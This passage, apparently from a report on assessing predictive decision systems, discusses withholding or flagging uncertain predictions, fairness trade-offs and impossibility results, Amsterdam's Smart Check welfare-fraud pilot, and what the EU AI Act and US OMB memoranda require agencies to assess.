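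Showing clinicians the model's wrong predictions made their decisions less accurate. Withholding those predictions brought unnecessary treatments back down to the level seen without a model, but did not reduce missed treatments, which may be more dangerous for these patients than unnecessary ones.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools at work, but by 2 points among those who had. Experience might therefore help, although the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people, and the study was too small to test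 the difference.

The experiment tested withholding under unusually favorable conditions. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were right. A real system has to estimate which predictions are wrong, so it would show some wrong ones and hide more of the right ones.

However, the clinicians judged written cases rather than real patients, and they always decided the cases without a model before those with one. Tiredness or practice could therefore explain some of the difference between working alone and working with the model. An employment office that makes one prediction per person might also see a smaller effect, because withholding that prediction would leave no others on the screen. In an earlier study of wildlife photographs, where people saw either the whole prediction or nothing, withholding reduced the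 harm from wrong predictions.

These results affect how many cases an office should refer to caseworkers, since the drawbacks of a referral include the caseworker's mistakes. Suppose an office looks at the years before it had a model and estimates that caseworkers miss 31 of every 100 people who need help. If they miss 42 once they know that the model has made no decision, the office has underestimated their mistakes and will refer too many cases.

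### Withholding a prediction or adding a warning

Instead of hiding an uncertain prediction, an office could show it with a warning. *Unequal Uncertainty* calls the first approach selective abstention and the second selective friction, and compares them under British law. Both use the same test. If H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no prediction, the system intervenes when:

H(p) ≥ τ

With τ = 0.8 bits, this covers probabilities from about 0.24 to 0.76. The accountant's 0.16 chance of long-term unemployment falls outside this range, so the caseworker sees the prediction as usual. The stage designer's 0.26 falls inside it, so the caseworker sees either no prediction (with abstention) or 0.26 next to a yellow flag (with friction).

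The Equality Act 2010 prohibits two kinds of discrimination that could apply. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. *Unequal Uncertainty* considers this unlikely here, because entropy depends on many things besides group membership.

Indirect discrimination is a more plausible claim. It occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. For abstention, the argument has three steps:

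1. The cutoff τ is a rule that applies to everyone.
2. Models are often less certain about groups with little data. More people in those groups therefore go through a slower process that depends on which loan officer or caseworker they get.
3. Reducing wrong refusals is a legitimate aim, but the organisation must show that unaided decisions are actually better and that no less discriminatory method would do.

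The third step is hard for abstention to pass because a warning could be used instead. A warning keeps everyone in the same process and doesn't discard the prediction, so it is more likely to be proportionate. *Unequal Uncertainty* therefore considers this kind of friction legally preferable to abstention, but not automatically lawful.

The paper also lists recalibration and separate cutoffs for each group as alternatives to abstention. Separate cutoffs carry their own legal risk. If an office openly applied a different cutoff to women, a woman disadvantaged by it might claim direct discrimination, which the Act almost never allows an office to justify.

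Public authorities in Britain must also actively consider equality when they adopt such a system. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The breach did not depend on proof that the software was biased. A public office should therefore find out how often it would flag or withhold predictions for each group before using either method.

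A warning about uncertainty can still do harm. Suppose a model predicts that a loan applicant will probably repay but flags the prediction as uncertain, and the flag makes the lender suspicious enough to refuse the loan. If applicants from one ethnic group get more flags, they will also get more of these refusals, despite the model's favourable predictions. *Unequal Uncertainty* regards this as the central risk of friction.

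A warning may also have no effect. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS risk scores in sentencing if the reports carried five written warnings about the scores' limits. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that such warnings are unlikely to make judges more sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate the tool and the score may influence them anyway. People may also stop noticing flags if a system flags too many cases.

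The paper therefore describes friction's effect on the quality of decisions as uncertain. The clinicians' experiment cannot settle this because it compared withholding predictions with showing them without a warning. The legal argument for friction would be much weaker if warnings led to worse decisions than withholding predictions did.

An employment office could compare the two before using either on real clients. It could give its caseworkers the files of past job seekers who received no support and whose outcomes it knows. For each file, it would choose at random whether to show the prediction with a flag, withhold it, or leave out any mention of a model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed cases from 31% to 42%, it would need about 300 files of people who became long-term unemployed for each version, and as many again for every group it wanted to examine separately. It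 would also need files of people who found work quickly, because otherwise a version that led caseworkers to support everyone would look perfect.

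## Where fairness and safety requirements agree and conflict

An office that compares versions of a system group by group may find that one version misses fewer people in total while another treats the groups more equally. Safety then favors the first version and fairness the second. Often both support the same choice, particularly when the problem comes from poor data about one group.

### Better data about a neglected group

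An employment office that knows little about what jobs non-Germans had before they came to Germany will probably make more mistakes about them, and a fairness metric could show this. The office will also have more epistemic uncertainty about how often it harms them. Asking about their earlier jobs would help with both problems.

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), Irene Chen, Fredrik Johansson and David Sontag recommend, on fairness grounds, collecting more data instead of constraining the model when a gap in accuracy comes from too few cases or missing features. The number of similar cases can differ greatly by race. In the census data that O'Neill and Costello used, 75% of white people belong to groups of at least 100 with identical recorded features, compared with 25% of non-white people. Developers often handle small groups by simplifying the model, which pools them with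 larger ones. This improves average accuracy, but the model may lose what was distinctive about the small groups.

Collecting data can also do harm. An agency that wanted data from 400 fraud inspections in each of two groups would have to inspect 4% of the households in a group of 10,000 and 80% in a group of 500. And more data doesn't correct a bad label. A hospital that uses costs to measure illness would still underestimate how ill Black patients are if it had twice as many records of their costs.

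### Closing a gap by helping fewer people

Suppose two groups each include 200 people who need help. A model misses 10% of them in group 1 and 20% in group 2, or 60 people in total. The developer then changes the model so that it misses 20% in both groups. The model now satisfies the 5/4 limit on unequal harm, which it exceeded before. But it misses 80 people instead of 60, and nobody in group 2 is better off.

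In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term "levelling down" for narrowing a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off. They imagine a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer can first reclassify some Black patients from low to high risk, which finds more cancers but leads to more unnecessary scans. At some point, further changes of this kind would reduce accuracy too much. The developer can still shrink the gap by reclassifying some white patients from high to low risk, but the model then misses more of their cancers.

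Developers can do this unintentionally, because they usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies the fairness metric. Suppose the remaining low-risk Black patients have at most a 25% chance of cancer. Flagging one of them adds at least 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 expected errors. Removing the flag from a white patient with a 55% chance adds only 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, so removing flags looks like the more accurate way to close the gap.

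If a missed cancer counts as 4 units of harm and an unnecessary scan as 1, flagging the Black patient reduces expected harm from 1 to 0.75, while removing the white patient's flag raises it from 0.45 to 2.2. Levelling down is therefore much less attractive under a loss function that reflects harm.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both closed gaps partly by lowering the rate of the group that had been doing better. The usual reports don't show this because they give only the difference between groups. In the example above, a report would show the gap falling from 10 points to 0, but not the 20 extra people missed.

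Taking something from one group is not levelling down if the other group gains from it. For example, an office with a fixed number of places may have to move some from group 1 to group 2. If it then misses 15% in each group, it still misses 60 people in total, and group 2 has gained what group 1 lost. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that do nothing for the other group.

A proposed alternative is to use minimum rate constraints. If the model must find at least 90% of those in need in every group, it must improve for group 2, and the number missed falls from 60 to 40. But if one in four of the extra people selected needs help, reaching those 20 people requires 80 more places.

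### Calibrated scores and equal error rates

An office needs calibrated scores to decide when a referral is worth its cost. But calibration generally rules out equal error rates when one group needs help more often than another.

In the first section's table of 200 job seekers, 40% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 stay unemployed. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but among the people who stay unemployed, the average score is 0.5 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 2.

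A short calculation shows why recalculating the scores cannot remove every such difference. Let p be the share of a group that stays unemployed, a the average score of those people, and b the average score of everyone else in the group. If the scores are calibrated, their average over the whole group is p:

p × a + (1 − p) × b = p

Rearranging gives:

b = p × (1 − a + b)

If a and b are the same in both groups but p differs, this can hold only when b = 0 and a = 1, which means the model would have to predict every outcome perfectly. This is the core of the proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan.

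Alexandra Chouldechova derived a similar result for yes-or-no decisions in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let v be the share of selected people who have the outcome, and t the share of people with the outcome whom the model selects. The share of people without the outcome whom it selects anyway is then:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

Suppose v and t are both 60% in two groups of 100, and p is again 40% and 30%. In group 1, the model selects 40 people, including 16 of the 60 without the outcome. In group 2, it selects 30 people, including 12 of the 70 without the outcome. The false positive rates are 27% and 17%. If the model selected people for fraud investigations, innocent people in group 1 would be more likely to be investigated than innocent people in group 2.

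Geoff Pleiss and colleagues showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) that a calibrated model can equalise at most one kind of error between groups. Their method picks people at random from the group with the lower error and replaces their scores with that group's average. To give people who stay unemployed an average score of 0.4 in both groups of the job seekers' table, the office would have to give everyone in group 1 a score of 0.4. It could then no longer use the scores to distinguish between people in that group, which is a severe case of levelling down.

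If the office's aim is equal opportunity, it would do better to leave the scores alone and change the decisions. In the table, the office supports 75% of those who stay unemployed in group 1 and 50% in group 2. It could raise group 2's share to 75% by also supporting half of the people there with a score of 0.2. This would take about 38 more places, of which about 8 would go to people who need one. Caseworkers could still trust the scores, but someone with a score of 0.2 would have a 50% chance of support in group 2 and none in group 1.

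### Equalising decisions by referring cases

By referring some cases, a model can meet fairness conditions that it could not meet if it decided every case. Suppose the office refers 25 people with a score of 0.6 from group 1 and 25 with a score of 0.2 from group 2. This leaves the model to decide 25 cases at 0.6 and 50 at 0.2 in each group. Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration all hold for the decided cases, and the referral rates are equal.

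Nicolas Schreuder and Evgenii Chzhen studied this possibility in *Classification with Abstention but without Disparities* (2021). They derived the most accurate model that satisfies demographic parity and abstains at a fixed rate, and found in experiments that moderate rates could avoid the usual loss of accuracy. Abstention can make a fair rule more useful, but it isn't needed to satisfy equalized odds, because an office that supports everyone always does so. O'Neill and Costello's summary of the paper is therefore too strong when it says that some criteria, such as equalized odds, cannot always be met without abstention.

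In the example, though, the inequality has only moved to the people referred. Of these, 15 in group 1 and 5 in group 2 will stay unemployed. If the caseworkers support everyone from group 1 and nobody from group 2, as the model would have done, all the original gaps return. The office also chose people for referral by group rather than by how unsure the model was about them, so caseworkers may spend less time on the cases where they could prevent the most harm.

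### Harm that comes later or falls on a few

A fairness rule can also hurt the group it is meant to protect. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), by Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and colleagues, shows how with a simple model of lending. In its simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. A loan therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds.

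Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 applicants, and the lender accepts the likeliest to repay first. The average includes rejected applicants, whose scores stay the same:

| Loans granted | Chance of repayment among the last 20 accepted | Average change in the group's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40 | 75% | +14.3 |
| 60 | 50% | +6.8 |
| 80 | 40% | −5.3 |

A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan would approve 20% of the disadvantaged group. Demographic parity requires it to approve the same share of both groups. If it approves 40% of the other group, the rule raises the disadvantaged group's approval rate to 40% and helps that group. At 60%, the disadvantaged group gains less than it would have without the rule, and at 80% its average score falls.

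Liu, Dean and colleagues proved that equal opportunity can also do harm in this way. They found that fairness rules do better when the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group's creditworthiness, a plausible error if the lender's data about that group are poor. Their model covers only one round of lending, and a credit score is a limited measure of welfare. Still, a lender could run the same calculation before adopting a rule.

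Minimising total harm can concentrate the harm on a small group. Suppose 10,000 households include a minority of 200. Model A wrongly withdraws a benefit from 1% of all households, or 100. Model B wrongly withdraws it from 20 households in the majority and 60 in the minority. B harms 20 fewer households in total, but it harms 30% of the minority.

Judging models only by the worst-off group can be just as misleading. A model that harms 10% of both groups would rank above one that harms 11% of the minority and 1% of the majority, even though the first would harm 1,000 households and the second 120. An agency can avoid both mistakes by setting a maximum harm rate for each group, then choosing the model that harms the fewest households within those limits. Minimum rate constraints work similarly.

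### What a small group can show

Any such limit applies to a true rate that the agency can only estimate. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) presents the statistical test that Ferrara recommends instead of a fixed limit on the gap between groups.

The auditor counts the people selected and not selected, inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, the test uses the usual 95% confidence interval:

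(r₁ − r₂) ± 1.96 × √( r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂ )

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' selection rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in them. The test finds a violation of demographic parity if the interval excludes zero. With 10,000 people in each group and rates of 50% and 48%, the interval runs from 0.6 to 3.4 points, so the test flags a gap that a 10-point limit would allow.

If any count is below 30, the auditor uses a Bayesian method. The auditor starts by treating all combinations of rates as equally plausible, uses the data to update how plausible each combination is, and then draws many plausible values of the gap. The auditor reports a violation if the middle 95% of those values excludes zero.

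In a group of ten, the evidence has to be strong. If the agency refuses 30% of applicants overall, it must have refused at least six of the ten before the test reports that the group is at a disadvantage. The number rises to eight at an overall rate of 40%, and to nine at 50%. If the agency refuses 90% of everyone, even ten refusals out of ten prove nothing. When it has refused all n members of a group, the lower end of the 95% interval for the group's refusal rate is:

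0.025^(1/(n + 1))

For ten people this is 72%. It passes 90% only when n reaches 35.

Ferrara and colleagues randomly split COMPAS and the census data 20 times each and compared the test with a fixed 10-point limit. For one small group in COMPAS, the limit flagged a violation in roughly half of the splits, while the test never did. An auditor who checks many groups still has to expect false alarms, because at the 5% level the test would flag around five of every 100 fairly treated groups.

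A negative result doesn't show that a small group is safe. If the agency refuses half of all applicants but has an 80% chance of refusing each member of a group of ten, the test would miss this disadvantage about 62% of the time. Even if an agency finds no wrongful withdrawals among ten households, the true rate could be as high as 28%. A safety assessor should therefore look at the worst plausible rate as well as the test result, and collect more cases if that rate would be unacceptable.

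### Amsterdam's welfare fraud pilot

Amsterdam took more care over fairness than most cities. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that investigators could demand bank records or visit homes without warning, and that more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and save €2.4 million a year.

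The model used 15 features and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose calculations people can read, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's entry *Researchworthiness*, one employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

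| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with no need for investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second row as its fairness metric, to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% worse off. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those who were not Dutch were 70% more likely to be flagged (third row). By the measure in the last row, non-Dutch applicants did better, because their flags were more often right. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applicants in these data needed investigation, so the conflict Chouldechova described applies. But the labels for who needed investigation came from earlier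 staff decisions, which may have been biased.

To correct the model, the city changed the weights of its training cases. Among applicants whom staff had considered worth investigating, it gave less weight to those with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. Among the others, it did the reverse. The gap between the two nationality groups in the city's chosen metric almost disappeared, but the differences in how often flags were wrong grew. So did the disadvantage of full-time parents, a group the city had not checked for bias. Lighthouse Reports calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed. The theorem rules out full equality on every measure, but a more accurate model could still narrow several gaps at once.

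The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the register lists it as April to July. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

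The model probably produced the extra flags because its cutoff was too low. Staff had marked more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women. A wrongful flag rate 22% higher for women could easily be random variation if the rate for men was 10%, but would be unlikely to be chance if the rate for men was 30%.

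In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with such bias. The project's staff had wanted about another year of testing. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy.

After stopping the model, the city went back to screening by caseworkers, which was also biased. It had already tested the caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. A former data scientist on the project told reporters for the Pulitzer Center article that going back to caseworker screening was also a decision with bias in it.

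### Is fairness part of safety?

Varshney proposes safety as a common framework for everything developers should consider beyond accuracy, including fairness, robustness and interpretability. This helps in practice because an agency that treats discrimination as a hazard must look for its causes and make someone responsible for preventing it. A hazard analysis might have shown the developers of the hospital model the effect of using cost as their label. Kroll and colleagues note that the developers missed this effect even though they were worried about bias.

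One objection is that describing unfairness as a safety problem reduces justice to the amount of harm done. Suppose an agency wrongly flags 2% of non-Dutch applicants and 1% of Dutch ones, and a flag means only a phone call. Nobody is severely harmed, so the difference doesn't count as a safety problem. But non-Dutch applicants can still reasonably object to being called more often because of their nationality.

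An agency could reply by counting unequal treatment as a loss in itself, as STPA allows. But if the agency gives that loss a weight, a large enough saving could outweigh it, which someone who thinks equal treatment is a right would not accept. Varshney ended his talk by asking the audience whether safety and ethics are the same thing.

Amsterdam consulted a council of 15 welfare recipients and advocates, who persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables. In March 2022 the council asked the city to end the experiment, arguing that the system affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead. The council objected to profiling applicants at all, so even a model with few errors and no gaps between groups would not have settled the dispute over legitimacy.

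Fairness is best treated as a separate requirement that safety methods can help meet. An agency can use a hazard analysis to look for the causes of discrimination, but it needs other reasons to show that it is permitted to make the decision this way.

### The case against predictive optimization

Some researchers think that many decision systems should not exist. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examine systems that use machine learning to predict people's future outcomes and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight important systems as case studies, and found the same flaws in all eight.

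Earlier sections covered several of these flaws, such as recorded outcomes that differ from what matters and populations that change. Wang and colleagues also argue that technical fixes cannot remove differences between groups, that people may change their behaviour to suit the model, and that giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up much of the promised saving.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such a system is illegitimate by default unless its developer explains how it avoids these flaws. This puts the burden of proof on the developer but is not a ban. In 2022 they described these systems as presumptively illegitimate, while in the 2024 journal version they argue that the systems fail on their own terms, a claim that evidence can test more directly.

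Defenders of prediction can point to the German records, where supporting the highest-scoring tenth of job seekers would have reached nearly three times as many of the long-term unemployed as choosing people at random. That is useful if the support works. After the Amsterdam pilot, Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had not systematically tried to correct. One reason is that a model can repeat a mistake across a whole city, but his question is a good reason to test the existing process too.

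Instead of having a model or a caseworker choose individuals, an office could support everyone in a district. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) cites work by Shirali and colleagues, who found in a simple mathematical model that choosing individuals beats choosing whole units, such as districts, only when inequality between units is low and the budget is high. Suppose 60 of 100 job seekers in one district need help and 10 of 100 in another. With 100 places, supporting the whole first district reaches 60 of the 70 people who need help, without predicting who they are. If 35 needed help in each district, the same policy would reach only half of them.

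Wang and her three co-authors later joined 31 other researchers in a broader proposal, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). It argues that developers should treat a deployed system as a change of policy and study its effects on people as well as its predictions. An accurate fraud model could fail by that standard if it frightened eligible people away from applying.

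Others want to rule out some uses altogether. Amnesty International is calling for a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms and wants agencies to stop using them now (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026). Adding safeguards may not win over the people affected. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not overcome their basic opposition to it.

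Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised Amsterdam informally, opposed Smart Check but suggested that the city use an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare and have not applied. If that model wrongly selected someone, the city would send an unnecessary letter instead of an investigator. The model would still need a fairness check because it could miss people in some groups more often than others, but the people it missed would be no worse off than before.

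## What the law requires to be assessed

Amsterdam chose its own fairness metric and decided for itself how much bias was reason enough to stop. Newer rules specify what some agencies must assess. The European Union treats safety and discrimination together. The US government first put them in separate categories, then merged the categories.

### Which systems are high-risk in the European Union

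Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) concern "high-risk" systems, which pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. These rights include social security as well as protection from discrimination, so an assessor working under the Act would have to consider wrongful benefit withdrawals even if they were equally common in every group.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring, credit scoring and access to vocational training. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services. The Act's preamble includes support after job loss among these benefits and services, so the employment office's scores very probably count as high-risk.

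The developer of a listed system can claim an exemption if the system does only a narrow or preparatory task. But a system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, as the office does with its scores. Leaving the final decision to a caseworker does not exempt a system either, because under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement alone does not make a system low-risk. The draft also treats linked systems as one if together they materially influence a decision. An office with one model to predict durations, another to rank clients and a third to choose referrals would have to assess all three together.

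### What the AI Act requires

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. An office that builds and uses its own model is both provider and deployer.

Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to keep the analysis up to date. The provider must first try to remove or reduce each risk through design, then control any risk that remains, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be acceptable, but the Act sets no numerical limit, so the provider has to judge, for example, how many wrongful refusals are acceptable.

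The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The definition doesn't specify what to do when nobody knows the probability. An agency that knows only a range for its error rate could report the whole range, the midpoint or the rate from one small test.

Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, staff at the debt collection centre misread a checkbox that another part of the administration had ticked. The provider of a risk model could argue that such a mistake was not its responsibility.

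Three other articles bear on the model and the people who use it:

- Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It names no fairness metric.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. It does not require evidence that they catch its mistakes.
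- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. The choice of metric matters, because high accuracy can hide missed cases, as it did for the German job seekers.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before first using a system. The employment office would have to describe:

- the process in which it will use the scores
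- how long and how often it will use them
- which groups of people the scores are likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- how staff will oversee the system
- what the office will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

This duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, lenders that score people's creditworthiness, and insurers that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. An ordinary employer that screens job applications does not have to do this assessment, although its screening system is high-risk.

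### When the European duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the uses in Annex III, the new date is 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then get different treatment:

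| System | When the duties begin |
|---|---|
| First used on or after 2 December 2027 | Immediately |
| Already in use, intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
| Already in use, private sector only | Only if the design changes significantly |

An employment office that began scoring people in November 2027 would have almost three years to comply. A company that had already sold a credit scoring system could keep selling unchanged copies to new lenders without meeting the new requirements. This is a weakness because the same model can be less accurate for a new lender whose applicants differ from those in the training data.

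EU data protection law already requires an impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The office can reuse relevant parts of it for its assessment under Article 27.

The European Union also added Article 4a, which allows providers and deployers to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. This could help organisations like the Dutch bank that did not test for ethnic bias because of how it interpreted privacy law. Providers and deployers must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, which may make it harder to repeat the test a year later. Article 4a does not require deployers to use sensitive data in this way.

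### Two categories become one in the United States

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. These rules do not apply to private lenders, private employers, or state agencies such as Michigan's unemployment agency.

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024) defined two categories of AI whose output an agency used as a principal basis for a decision. The AI was "safety-impacting" if the decision could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, infrastructure or strategic assets. It was "rights-impacting" if the decision concerned a particular person or organisation and significantly affected civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. Controlling a dam was safety-impacting, deciding who could receive a benefit was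 rights-impacting, and medical diagnosis was both.

Agencies had to follow nine practices for any safety-impacting or rights-impacting use, and six more if the use was rights-impacting. A system for controlling a dam needed only the general checks on performance and risk, while a system for choosing who gets support also needed checks for discrimination.

In April 2025, four months after the deadline for these practices, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, replaced both categories with "high-impact" AI. Agencies had a year to adopt seven practices for all such uses. The number exaggerates the change, because some of the seven combine several older practices, but important tests disappeared:

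| Requirement | 2024 memorandum, rights-impacting uses | 2025 memorandum, high-impact uses |
|---|---|---|
| Test the system before use | Yes | Yes |
| Compare the model's performance across demographic groups | Yes | Not specified |
| Check for features that stand in for a protected characteristic | Yes | Not specified |
| Assess how the wider system could fail, including through its users | Yes | Not specified |
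| Notify people of adverse decisions made with AI | Yes | Not specified |
| Offer a human alternative to the AI | Where practicable, with exceptions such as fraud detection | Not specified, except an option to leave a pilot when possible |
| Offer human review and appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate |

Agencies must still consider effects on civil rights, plan how to reduce unlawful discrimination, and monitor for harmful effects that may be unlawful. Doing this well would be hard without comparing groups, but an agency could now complete the paperwork without calculating any differences between them.

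The merger had some benefits. Agencies no longer have to decide whether a use affects safety, rights or both, and people affected by a safety-related system gained a way to appeal. The 2025 memorandum also requires agencies to compare the expected benefit with their existing process and to consider the effects of not using AI. Amsterdam made this kind of comparison when it examined its caseworkers' bias as well as the model's.

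Another change could leave more people without protection. The 2024 memorandum presumed that a listed use was rights-impacting if it would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. The 2025 presumption applies only when the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. If a caseworker reads a score along with interview notes and a work history, an agency could more easily argue that the use is not high-impact, though it would have to document its reasons.

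The newer memorandum also exempts pilots of limited scale and duration, although agencies must still apply the practices where practicable. OMB's earlier exception for testing generally did not cover real-world use. Amsterdam did not discover that its model's bias had reversed until it tried the model on real applications, so a pilot can be the stage when an agency knows least about the harm it may cause.

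The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has since interpreted the high-impact category narrowly for hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports OPM's view that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants is unlikely to need the additional risk management. Yet OMB lists pre-employment screening among the uses it presumes to be high-impact. The two positions are compatible if the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision. An agency could test whether that condition holds by counting how often its staff reject applicants with high scores and accept those with low ones.

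### What an assessor would have to produce

Suppose a European employment office builds the job-seeker model and starts using it in 2028, and a US federal agency that helps unemployed veterans uses a similar one. If the American agency treats the scores as a principal basis for its decisions and the current rules remain in place, the main documents would be:

| Subject | European office | US federal agency |
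|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Description of the process and how often the office uses the scores | Purpose, costs and expected benefit compared with the existing process |
| Possible harm | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the groups likely to face them | Effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties |
| Data | Examination for bias and gaps | Summary of data quality, including any information about protected groups |
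| Performance | Accuracy and the metrics used | Results of tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Human role | Oversight measures and who carries them out | Staff training, oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe |
| If something goes wrong | Internal responsibilities and complaints procedure | Monitoring, human review and appeals |
| Approval | Declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements, and notice of the rights assessment to the supervisory authority | Comments from an independent reviewer within the agency, and the signature of the official who accepts the risk |

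Both assessments are broader than a fairness audit because they cover safety as well as discrimination. The American agency has more freedom to decide how to look for discrimination.

### What an assessor could leave out

Neither set of rules specifically requires an office to report how often its model refers people in each group to a caseworker. Even the comparison OMB required in 2024 could have missed a large difference in referral rates, because it concerned the model's performance. A careful assessor might still treat long waits for non-Germans as a risk to their rights, and a British authority might have to examine such waits under its equality duty.

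The rules do not require a measure of uncertainty either. Suppose an office tests its model on 40 non-Germans and is right about 34 of them. It could report an accuracy of 85% without adding that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 93%. It also would not have to estimate epistemic uncertainty about an individual client, such as the woman who ran a bakery for 25 years. The 2024 memorandum came closer, because it required agencies to document whether their data were broad enough for the range of cases the AI might encounter. An assessor following it should have noticed that the records left out self-employed people. European technical standards could still add more specific requirements before December 2027.

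An office could also meet either set of rules without the analysis of the whole control structure that STPA requires. Under Article 27, it must describe its process and oversight, but it doesn't have to trace who controls whom or what feedback each person receives. The 2024 memorandum required agencies to consider failures of "the broader system", including those that arise from its users. That could have led an assessor to notice that the caseworker cannot see the date of an income record, but the memorandum did not prescribe a method for finding such problems.

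The AI Act and the US memoranda also exclude software that only follows rules written by people. Michigan's fraud software and Australia's Robodebt scheme would therefore probably fall outside both. An agency can still choose to assess such software, as the Dutch city did with a fundamental rights assessment of its rule engine, Avola.
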